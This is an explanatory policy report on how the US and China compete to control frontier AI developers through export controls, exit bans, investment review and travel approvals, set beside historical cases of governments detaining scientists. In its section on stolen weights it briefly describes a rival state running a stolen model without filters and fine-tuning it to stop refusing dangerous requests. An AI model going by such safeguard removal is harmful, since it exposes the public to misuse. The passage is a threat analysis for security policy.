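# How governments compete for control of frontier AI developers and their researchers

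## What a government needs in order to control an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies and institutes that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments now compete over where these few developers are based, who works for them and who may use their models. In 2026, China restricted the travel of two founders but left their software running, while the United States restricted access to models but not travel. In March, Chinese officials called the two Singapore-based founders of the start-up Manus to Beijing and told them they could not leave the country, according to three unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times and relayed in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In June, the American government ordered the developer Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees,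 away from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Governments want control over AI developers partly because their armed forces buy the models and want to set the terms. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Lawfare reported. Models that find flaws in software are also useful to both attackers and defenders. The economic stakes are large too, and officials describe them in terms of national standing. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote in April that the real threat was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard" (quoted in Gordon (2026), *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). Governments also fear dependence. The June order reached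 Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown the same day, with no notice to customers abroad.

In late 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Meta and xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A developer's home government is that of the country where the developer is based or was founded. Manus started in Beijing and moved to Singapore, so both China and Singapore are its home governments.

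### The five things a government can hold

A government can try to hold a developer's people, its model weights, access to its models, its compute, or the company itself.

A researcher can move to another country with a visa and a plane ticket, bringing tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents do not fully record. Nobody can copy a researcher, but colleagues can learn from one, sometimes very fast. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked twenty specialists how the methods behind frontier models leak. The specialists rated human routes, from recruited informants to careless talk, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. Some of the most valuable ideas in the field are compact enough to be revealed in a chat at a party, but a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of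 lines of code, too much for anyone to memorise.

Even excellent researchers can build little without compute. Good methods reduce how much they need. According to public reports that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing and money. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and outside analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

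Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Running the model requires a copy of them and enough computers. RAND (2024) put the weights of a frontier model at terabytes, which is enough for an alert security team to notice an unusual transfer, but the disks needed to hold them would fit in a suitcase. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not find out, and nobody can recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Guarding weights also gets harder as a developer gains customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of the chips that run them, notes that serving a model spreads it across rented chips and shared data centres in many places.

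Model access is the use of a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, without a copy of its weights. The model's owner can grant access across borders instantly and withdraw it just as fast. A customer with only access keeps the answers already received but has no right to more. Customers cannot copy the model itself, though a rival can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The developer can also monitor how customers use the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for thirty days to catch misuse, so a foreign ministry that uses Fable leaves a record of its questions with an American company.

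Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. Chips can be shipped, but a data centre and its power supply stay where they are, and adding compute requires making more chips and building more data centres. Developers already needed large amounts in 2024, when RAND's figures put OpenAI's GPT-4 at thousands of chip-years of work and a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A country that has compute but none of the other things a developer needs can rent it out or run models whose makers publish the weights. This has some value, but the country still lacks a frontier developer.

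A company can change its owners and legal seat through paperwork. Nobody can duplicate the company, although its staff can leave and found another. It is valuable to a government mostly because its directors, who must obey the country's courts and ministries, can hand over weights, cut off access and close data centres. They cannot stop employees from resigning, and a company that has lost its people, weights and compute has only a name and some contracts left. Moving the legal seat also does not settle which government controls the company. Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025, and China still ordered Meta to give up its purchase of the company the following April.

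### A stolen copy of the weights

Suppose a rival state obtains the complete weights of a leading model but has none of the developer's staff and only a few hundred suitable chips.

In the first month, the government's engineers have to work out the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit. RAND thought an attacker might infer this from the structure of the weights, and it is also small enough for one engineer to remember. The engineers can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and train it a little further (fine-tuning) to stop it refusing dangerous requests. This may be all an intelligence agency needs if it wants to search a few important programs for flaws.

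A rival that steals a model cannot offer it to a whole country without a lot of money and chips. *CloakLM* says a competitor could serve stolen weights at "negligible marginal cost", which is true of copying the weights but badly misleading about running the model at scale. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At half a cent, a billion tokens cost $5,000, which any government can afford. Some 16 trillion tokens cost $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, and four million people using ten thousand tokens a day would use about that many in a year. Prices and models have changed since, but the basic problem remains. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which training stays at about GPT-4's level while the computing used to run models grows a hundredfold.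 A thief who wanted to match the leading developers' volume of use would then pay far more to run the model than the theft had saved on training. Export controls may also keep a rival that has the money from getting the chips.

A stolen model falls behind the developer's newer models over the first year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to a threefold gain each year, and that developers were also increasing their training compute about fivefold a year. If both trends held, the developer's model a year later would have roughly fifteen times the effective compute of the stolen one.

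The rival can still use the year to adapt the model to its own tasks, compress it to run on fewer chips, and study the weights for clues about the methods used to make it. It can also have the model write research code, and a sufficiently capable model will do the work of some of the engineers the rival lacks. The shortage of chips will still hold the rival back, because every experiment uses some and training a successor takes far more than a few hundred. After twelve months, the rival will most likely have a specialised model that is useful but outdated, which gives it a strong reason to steal the next one.

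Stolen know-how, unlike stolen weights, can't be run, but it can improve the models a state trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who learned the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, provided it had the chips, data and engineers. A state with plenty of compute therefore gains more from recruiting people than from obtaining weights, while the reverse is true for a state with little.

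### The legal instruments

Most of the powers that governments use to control AI developers block sales, travel or conversations. Only the compulsory production order requires a developer to supply anything.

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before named goods, software or technology go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. It can also tell a single company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that an activity needs a licence because it may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Export controls work best on compute, which has to pass through customs, but they can also cover model weights. The June 2026 order applied them to model access. The government had not published the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export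 Controls Directive"* (2026) inferred that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and called the order's breadth unprecedented.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which American law treats as an export to that person's country. Under *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, that country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form in which a program runs. Letting someone read a plan can be a release, and so can a conversation or hands-on training, as *Deemed Export*, a guide from Stanford's SLAC physics laboratory, explains. Holders of American green cards are exempt, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*. The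 rule therefore limits what a developer may tell some of its own staff.

An exit ban is an order that stops a person from leaving a country. China routinely imposes one on people it may investigate, according to Gordon. A ban applies only to people, and only to those already on the government's territory. The Manus founders lived in Singapore, so China could impose a ban on them only after they answered a summons to the country. A ban can stop researchers from taking their knowledge abroad in person, but it cannot make them do good research.

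Investment review is a government's power to examine, block or reverse a foreign purchase of a company on security grounds. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States handles these reviews for the US government, and China's National Development and Reform Commission issued the order against Meta's purchase of Manus. The power applies to the company, but it is much less effective at controlling people and know-how once a deal has closed. Gordon reported that Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team by the time of the Chinese order.

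A supply-chain risk designation is an American finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which bars or limits its use in government work. The danger is that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, in the wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the military version of the power requires the Pentagon to find in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to notify Congress. A separate 2018 statute gives the supplier thirty days to respond and lets it challenge the designation in a federal appeals court, according to Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk*. Congress wrote both laws with foreign adversaries in mind, and Anthropic became the first American company to receive the designation in March 2026,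 Quartz (2026) reported. The designation puts pressure on the company by limiting its sales, but it also cuts the government's own access to the models. It gives the government no weights, staff or chips, which makes it an odd tool for an administration that wants to use the supplier's product.

Compulsory production orders come from Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise obtain it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government would use such an order against a developer to get access to its models and perhaps to compute. It is much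 less clear whether an order could also force staff to build something new. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, Lawfare argued that the threat's legal force depended entirely on what the government was demanding, and requiring a company to sell the Pentagon an existing service is very different from requiring it to retrain a model to the Pentagon's specification.

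The power also expires. Most of the Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but the Senate's text for a stopgap budget extended it to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The budget became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

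## How governments held, guarded and recruited scientists before AI

Governments used exit bans, travel permits and secrecy rules on physicists and engineers long before they used them on AI researchers. Between 1934 and 1955, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States each held scientists who wanted to leave. Holding scientists was usually easy, but getting useful work out of them afterwards was much harder and depended mostly on the equipment and responsibility the government was willing to give them.

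### Pyotr Kapitsa and his laboratory

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa went to England in 1921 with official permission and stayed to work under Ernest Rutherford at Cambridge. He built machines there to produce very strong magnetic fields and very low temperatures. The Royal Society gave £15,000 for a laboratory to house them, according to a 1935 press report, *Loss to Cambridge*. The laboratory, called the Mond, opened in 1933. Kapitsa kept his Soviet citizenship and visited home almost every year. From the late 1920s, Soviet officials offered him good terms to return, and he agreed to come back at an unspecified date.

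Pyotr Kapitsa made his usual visit to the Soviet Union in August 1934. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) recounts that at the end of September, as he prepared to return to Cambridge, the authorities told him he could not leave. They also took his passport, according to the Russian Academy of Sciences' *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza*. Kapitsa guessed at three reasons: a false report from England that he was doing war work, his likely value in a future war, and the behaviour of George Gamow, a Soviet physicist who had gone abroad in 1933 and stayed there. Kozhevnikov found no sign of military research at Cambridge but thinks the Gamow affair may well have influenced the decision.

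The exit ban kept Kapitsa in the Soviet Union with nothing to work on. He considered switching to physiology, but officials objected. In January 1935 the government announced a new Institute of Physical Problems with Kapitsa as its director, and then had to get him equipment. Talks with Cambridge went badly at first, perhaps because Rutherford still hoped for Kapitsa's release. They progressed after October 1935, when officials finally let Kapitsa write to Rutherford about the equipment. That autumn the university agreed to send apparatus to Moscow, including copies of the Mond Laboratory's main machines. Cambridge experts would travel with it to set it up, according to *Dispute Settled*, a London press report of January 1936.

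In April 1936 Kapitsa wrote to a deputy head of the Soviet government, comparing the government to someone who steals a neighbour's violin and uses it to hammer nails into a wall. He resumed research that autumn, after two lost years. Within a year he discovered superfluidity, the ability of very cold liquid helium to flow without friction, and he later received a Nobel prize. In 1938 he built a turbine for liquefying air, a step in making industrial oxygen, but getting Soviet factories to produce the turbine was harder than designing it.

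Detention also gave Kapitsa some leverage over the people who had detained him. He wrote to Stalin and other leaders on behalf of arrested colleagues, and the police released the theorists Vladimir Fock and Lev Landau after his appeals. But the government dismissed him from all his official posts in 1946, and he could not travel abroad until 1965, according to Scientific Russia.

The Soviet Union kept a world-class physicist by barring him from leaving, but it got results from him only after it built an institute and bought foreign equipment. Cambridge could have refused to sell the equipment, and a ban on its sale would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the pleas for his release did.

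### Guards and travel permits in the Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb depended on scientists who had fled Europe, and the Army was slow to trust them. Enrico Fermi left Fascist Italy in 1938 and became an American citizen only in 1944. *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in September 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, was withholding information from Fermi until the Army decided whether to clear him. After protests, the Army cleared him for a small part of the work at Columbia University. Until at least the summer of 1941, he and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard needed 90-day permits to travel inside the United States. Fermi's permit listed five places, including Washington and Chicago. He received full clearance only in late 1942.

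By then the government also worried about losing Fermi, and it did not allow him to fly. His wife Laura recalled that he could not walk alone in the evening or drive without an escort to a laboratory twenty miles from their home. The escort was John Baudino, a recent law graduate and former college football player. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, ordered Baudino never to let Fermi out of his sight. Baudino was also to listen to Fermi's conversations and hide that he understood Italian, according to a reader's comment under Wellerstein's article, signed Stan Norris, which cites the book *Racing for the Bomb*. Fermi and Baudino met on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's first reactor ran, and became good friends, according to the Nuclear Museum's *John M. Baudino*. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, also had an armed guard, a city detective named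 Julian Bernacchi, from early 1942 to April 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The project also divided its work into compartments, so that people learned only what their own job required. Groves originally planned to run the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos this way too, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, insisted that cleared scientists there should be free to discuss each other's problems. In March 1943 he invited Fermi to a three-week conference on bomb design, partly to make up for what the compartments had kept people from learning. To allow open discussion inside the laboratory, the project restricted what could leave it. Other laboratories could send information to Los Alamos but generally received none back.

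The Manhattan Project's security did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the project and spied for the Soviet Union. Stricter exclusion of foreign-born scientists would have kept Fuchs out, but it would also have removed Fermi, Szilard, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. Wellerstein doubts that the project would have worked without them, which seems right. Officials still worried in 1944 that Fermi might return to Italy after the war with what he knew, but he stayed in America.

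### The contest for German specialists after 1945

The Allies wanted German scientists and engineers both to use their knowledge and to keep other Allied powers from getting it. Britain held ten nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, for about six months from July 1945. According to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*, the aim was to put them out of Soviet reach. The British secretly recorded their conversations but did not put them to work, then let them return to Germany.

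The United States hired German specialists on contracts under Operation Paperclip. Its most famous recruits were Wernher von Braun and his rocket engineers, who had built the V-2 missile for Hitler. Thousands of prisoners had died in and around the tunnels where slave labourers assembled it. The leading specialists visited those tunnels regularly, and the Allies had no intention of punishing them for it. Mick writes that the Western Allies together took home only a few hundred specialists, since they relied more on captured documents. His figure can only cover the early years, because counts of Paperclip recruits through the 1950s come to around 1,600.

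The Soviet Union took about 3,000 specialists between 1945 and 1947. Most had already joined research laboratories in the Soviet zone of Germany, but few had meant to leave the country. On the night of 21 to 22 October 1946, the authorities put some 2,300 of them on trains, along with their families. Soldiers arrived with interpreters, told half-asleep families to pack, and promised a five-year contract, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* reports that the official in charge had received a list of 2,200 names about two weeks earlier. That number is close to Mick's figure for the people taken.

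Von Braun's group eventually did better, but in 1946 Helmut Gröttrup, who led the German rocket engineers on the Soviet side, had better working conditions and more influence over his work. The United States did not yet have a programme for future rockets. After deporting Gröttrup's team, the Soviet government settled it on an island, kept it apart from Soviet research, and had it reconstruct the V-2 and suggest improvements. Soviet engineers built the rockets. Their future chief designer, Sergei Korolev, regarded the Germans as potential competitors, according to a colleague quoted in Smithsonian Magazine.

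At first, many of the Germans deported to the Soviet Union worked hard, hoping this would get them sent home. But when they finished their projects, they received bonuses and then new targets. By about 1949, many leading scientists were refusing new responsibilities, and most of the others did what their managers required but stopped offering new ideas. At one institute, thirteen specialists stayed away from work for a week when the director ignored the end of their contracts. They came back only after the ministry extended the contracts by a year. Most of the deported Germans spent four to eight years in the Soviet Union, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*.

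Mick judges that the German rocket engineers in America were far more successful, personally and professionally, than those in the Soviet Union. This judgement is more about the Germans' careers than about the Soviet rocket programme, which wanted them mainly to transfer German technology and got much of what it wanted. It also doesn't prove that coercion held back the engineers in the Soviet Union. Kapitsa worked under coercion too, but unlike Gröttrup, he had his own institute and could choose his problems.

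### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents) came to the United States as a student in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 the US government accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. When he decided to return to China, the government stopped him from leaving.

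The State Department's *Telegram 354 from Geneva* records Chinese diplomats' 1955 account that American agents seized Qian's baggage on the grounds that it contained secret material. Officials told him on 23 August 1950 not to leave the country, arrested him on 7 September, and released him later that month on $15,000 bail. A Caltech dean later said that the seized papers were Qian's own research and published books. Qian kept his job but could not leave his county. Defence officials thought he knew too much to be allowed to go to China, while immigration officials wanted to deport him, and the two sides took five years to settle the matter.

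Qian was the best known of a larger group. The United States barred roughly 175 Chinese scientists and students from leaving (Xia, 2021, *Negotiating the Return of Civilians*), and China held about 40 Americans. The restrictions began as a way to withhold knowledge and became a bargaining tool. By 1954 American diplomats thought the bans were hurting their efforts to free the Americans. The Justice and Defense departments refused to review the Chinese cases unless the State Department promised to use these people in the bargaining, according to a State Department official's memorandum (Drumright, *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*).

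China freed eleven American airmen on 31 July 1955, the day before ambassadors from the two countries opened talks in Geneva. The United States revoked the order against Qian on 3 August, and it was the last such order in force, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*. Caltech's aerospace laboratories, known as GALCIT, date the revocation to 4 August and describe it as an exchange for the airmen. The timing is consistent with an exchange, but the Chinese documents that Xia translated present the airmen's release as an opening gesture meant to lead to talks between foreign ministers. On 7 August the PRC Foreign Ministry (1955) was still telling its negotiator to cite a letter from Qian as proof that Chinese students faced obstacles. On 10 September the two governments agreed on the return of civilians, and Qian sailed a week later.

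In China, Qian led the development of the Dongfeng missiles, according to the Nuclear Museum. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in America, called America's treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Kimball had a point, because China needed someone who could build up a whole field, and Qian could still do that in 1955, even though five years of delay would have made most of the secrets he knew out of date.

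Most of the others never left. In March 1955, orders still barred 129 technically trained Chinese from leaving, and only 36 of them had gone by September, according to the State Department's *Telegram 752 to Geneva* (1955). Some would probably have stayed anyway, though the years of waiting had also given them time to find jobs and start families. The bans restricted many people who posed little risk of leaving and failed to keep the most important scientist they covered.

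### What émigré chemists added to American invention

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measured how much a country gains on average when foreign scientists arrive, which these cases can't show. It studied chemists who fled the Nazis. In April 1933 the German government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors, and in 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austria. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in the two countries, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

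The study chose chemistry because inventors in that field usually patent their work. Physicists on the bomb project mostly produced secrets. The economists took 166 categories of American patents in which German or Austrian chemists had patented between 1920 and 1970. Sixty of these contained at least one patent by an émigré to America. The other 106, with patents only by other German and Austrian chemists, served as the comparison group. The economists then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own:

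*patents in a category and year = β × (émigré category, after the dismissals) + category effect + year effect + controls*

The category effect removes lasting differences between fields, and the year effect removes changes that affect all fields at once. β is the extra growth that remains in the émigrés' fields. Before any controls, average American patents per category and year rose from 149 to 287 in the émigrés' fields after 1933, and from 218 to 249 in the others. With all the controls, β was 75 extra patents a year, or 31 percent of the comparison group's average.

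Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, the economists predicted where they would work from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. The chemists had not chosen those fields with later American growth in mind. This method gave an increase of 71 percent. One explanation for the size of this estimate is that the émigrés often ended up in weaker fields because antisemitism kept them out of better ones. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

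Most of the gain came from Americans who entered the émigrés' fields, and most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Inventors already in the fields did not become more productive. Earlier work by Waldinger, which the paper cites, found large and lasting declines in research output at the German university departments that dismissed scientists.

The 31 percent figure is somewhat uncertain, partly because only 13 of the émigrés held American patents, so the study classifies whole fields by the work of very few people. When the economists accounted for each field's earlier growth trend, the estimates became less precise, many of the yearly effects lost statistical significance, and one version suggested that the main results were too high. The professors were also an elite, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary engineers. Other migrations had different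 effects. Borjas and Doran found that when Soviet mathematicians came to America, American mathematicians in the same fields published less, possibly because the two groups were competing for a fixed supply of journal space and other resources.

### How AI differs

The Soviet government needed two years and a shipment of machinery before Kapitsa could do useful work for it. A government that stole model weights could be using them within weeks if it had enough chips. Baudino guarded Fermi by staying close to him, but an escort can't see a file being copied out of a data centre. Guarding AI researchers, as some laboratories now do, therefore protects the people and what they know, while protecting the weights depends on computer security. Chips are more like Kapitsa's machinery, because a government can still stop a shipment of them.

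Groves could set Fermi's travel rules because the government ran the project and controlled access to it. Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies. Their employees can resign and join a competitor, and the companies can move work abroad or sue the government. A government that wanted Groves's powers would first have to bring the developers under its control, which is why some people propose an AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

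Fermi's early work on the chain reaction produced one open paper and then 16 secret reports, according to Physics Today's *Enrico Fermi in America*. AI researchers have published many of their methods, and some developers publish their weights, so an exit ban on one of these researchers keeps less from a rival than a ban on Fermi would have. It still denies the rival the researcher's tacit knowledge and, if the émigré chemists are a guide, the ability to draw other people into a field. Open papers and online courses now also draw some people in, so the arrival of a few stars might matter less than it did in 1933.

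Researchers who can't leave an AI laboratory could easily repeat the German engineers' slowdown. They could run the experiments their manager asks for but keep any better ideas to themselves, and the manager would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary unproductive year.

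## China's travel controls on AI researchers and their families

For years, China has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms. Since 2025 it has reportedly placed similar limits on people at private AI developers, first as advice and later as a requirement to get approval. Most of the evidence for these newer limits comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. A public regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, also lets ministries bar people who break technology-export rules from leaving the country, but it doesn't require researchers to ask permission before a trip.

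### From advice to approval

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, a Bloomberg article of 26 May 2026 reprinted by ThePrint, mentions this report. Some engineers at private firms already had to tell the authorities about their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

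Reports that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports also date from early 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that the controls at DeepSeek began in 2026 and that top researchers at other private companies must now surrender their passports to their employers. It credits Bloomberg, but the Bloomberg article in ThePrint mentions confiscated passports only at state-owned enterprises. The evidence that private firms other than DeepSeek collect passports is therefore weak.

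By May 2026, government agencies had begun telling selected founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they had to get approval before going abroad, not just report the trip, according to Bloomberg's sources. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank and employer, so a researcher could need approval when a more senior colleague did not. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the requirement covered or which roles officials might add. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

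The story's wide coverage adds little to its reliability, since The Next Web's report and heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* both relied on Bloomberg's article. The approval requirement is plausible because it resembles what China already does with state employees, but no official has confirmed it.

### The regulation of September 2026

Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's regulation on exit and entry as Decree 841 on 22 July 2026, and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Much of it concerns safety warnings for travellers, false visa applications and firms that handle travel papers. Article 4 gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) includes the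 Chinese text and an English translation.

| What the citizen did | Who can order the ban | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained travel documents by fraud or crossed the border illegally, and received administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
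| Broke export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another relevant State Council department | No limit given |

The technology rule is loosely worded. A breach only has to be one that "may endanger" (*keneng weihai*) industrial or technological security, so a ministry does not have to show any harm. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) says the action must endanger security, which is a stricter test than the one in the Chinese text. The word *deng*, roughly "and so on", follows both the list of regulations and the commerce ministry, which leaves room for other rules and ministries. But provincial governments cannot order this kind of ban.

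Specialists disagree about whether Article 4 allows exit bans on people who have not broken a rule. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC, argues that the article gives a clear legal basis for a ban wherever national security may be at risk, not only after a breach of export rules. It mentions the reported ban on a founder of Manus. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, argue that the authorities must find a breach and cannot bar someone merely because of their job or employer. The Chinese wording supports Song and Guan, because it requires both a breach and a possible danger to national security.

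A ministry could get around that limit by using an older law to keep an engineer with a clean record in the country. Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) already lets State Council departments stop citizens who may endanger national security and interests from leaving, and it does not require a breach. The 2026 regulation mainly makes the threat of an exit ban more explicit for people who handle controlled technology.

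Article 6 requires whoever orders a ban to give the banned person a written explanation of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. The authorities may withhold this explanation where giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or similar matters. Many bans over AI technology would probably fit the national security exception. Song and Guan say the notice must come before the ban, but Article 6 sets no time for it and names no appeal body. Chinese administrative law generally lets people ask a ministry to reconsider its decision or sue the ministry, but both are hard to do without knowing the grounds for the ban.

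Article 4 covers only Chinese citizens. A foreigner working at a Chinese laboratory who is suspected of a crime could still face an exit ban under Article 28 of the 2012 law, and CISTEC thinks the authorities might use that article against foreigners who break export controls.

The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong added that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how China applies the rules.

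### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, even for a short trip, according to passages translated in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had told several specialists to get their families' trips approved, and the sources expected the list of restricted people to grow. In *怕都跑去美國？*, the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) noted that this was not a blanket ban and that outsiders did not know whether it applied to the families of all restricted staff.

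China's older limits on people in sensitive posts sometimes covered their relatives too, according to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. 吳 also says the legal basis for extending the controls to families is the September regulation, but the text does not support this, because Article 4 doesn't mention relatives and doesn't cover a spouse who has broken no rule. Similarly, Song and Guan write that the spouses and children of officials in sensitive posts can in principle still apply for foreign residence under the ordinary rules. The family requirement therefore seems to rest on unpublished instructions, perhaps backed by the broad security clause of the 2012 law.

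吳 reports that officials want to stop technology from leaking through core staff or their close relatives, while outside observers suspect that officials want to prevent whole families from fleeing. The second motive would better explain why the controls cover children, because few children know anything about training a model. Officials might also feel safer letting a researcher attend a conference abroad if they can keep the family at home, because the researcher then has a strong reason to return.

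### What developers can release abroad

Beijing restricts the release of model weights much less than it reportedly restricts the people who produce them. But in July 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to China's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

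The commerce and science ministries published a milder proposal on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the outright bans would cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, as well as the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

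The commerce ministry explained the draft to the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). The draft would ban the export of tools that use AI to write and alter malicious code, and require a licence to export AI methods for finding software flaws. The controls apply to a developer's foreign business only if restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers can therefore keep using a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (which lets other programs send requests to the model). Installing that model on servers abroad counts as an export, but the developer can get an automatic licence if it controls the risk, for example by using its own cloud.

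Publishing restricted technology as open source also qualifies for an automatic licence, and the ministry says such exports can go ahead almost as soon as the developer reports them. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry said the draft was meant to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and encourage open source. It also called the revision routine and denied aiming it at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

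One part of the draft took effect at once, and exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, although the public could comment until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. The account also assured AI companies that they could continue their commercial work "as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

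Registration gives officials early notice of a release and a procedure they could tighten later, but they would have to act before the developer publishes the weights. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*, Graham Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would prompt a clampdown, because officials believe, probably correctly, that they already control the internet at home. The proposed ban on tools that write malicious code suggests that officials worry more about cyberattacks.

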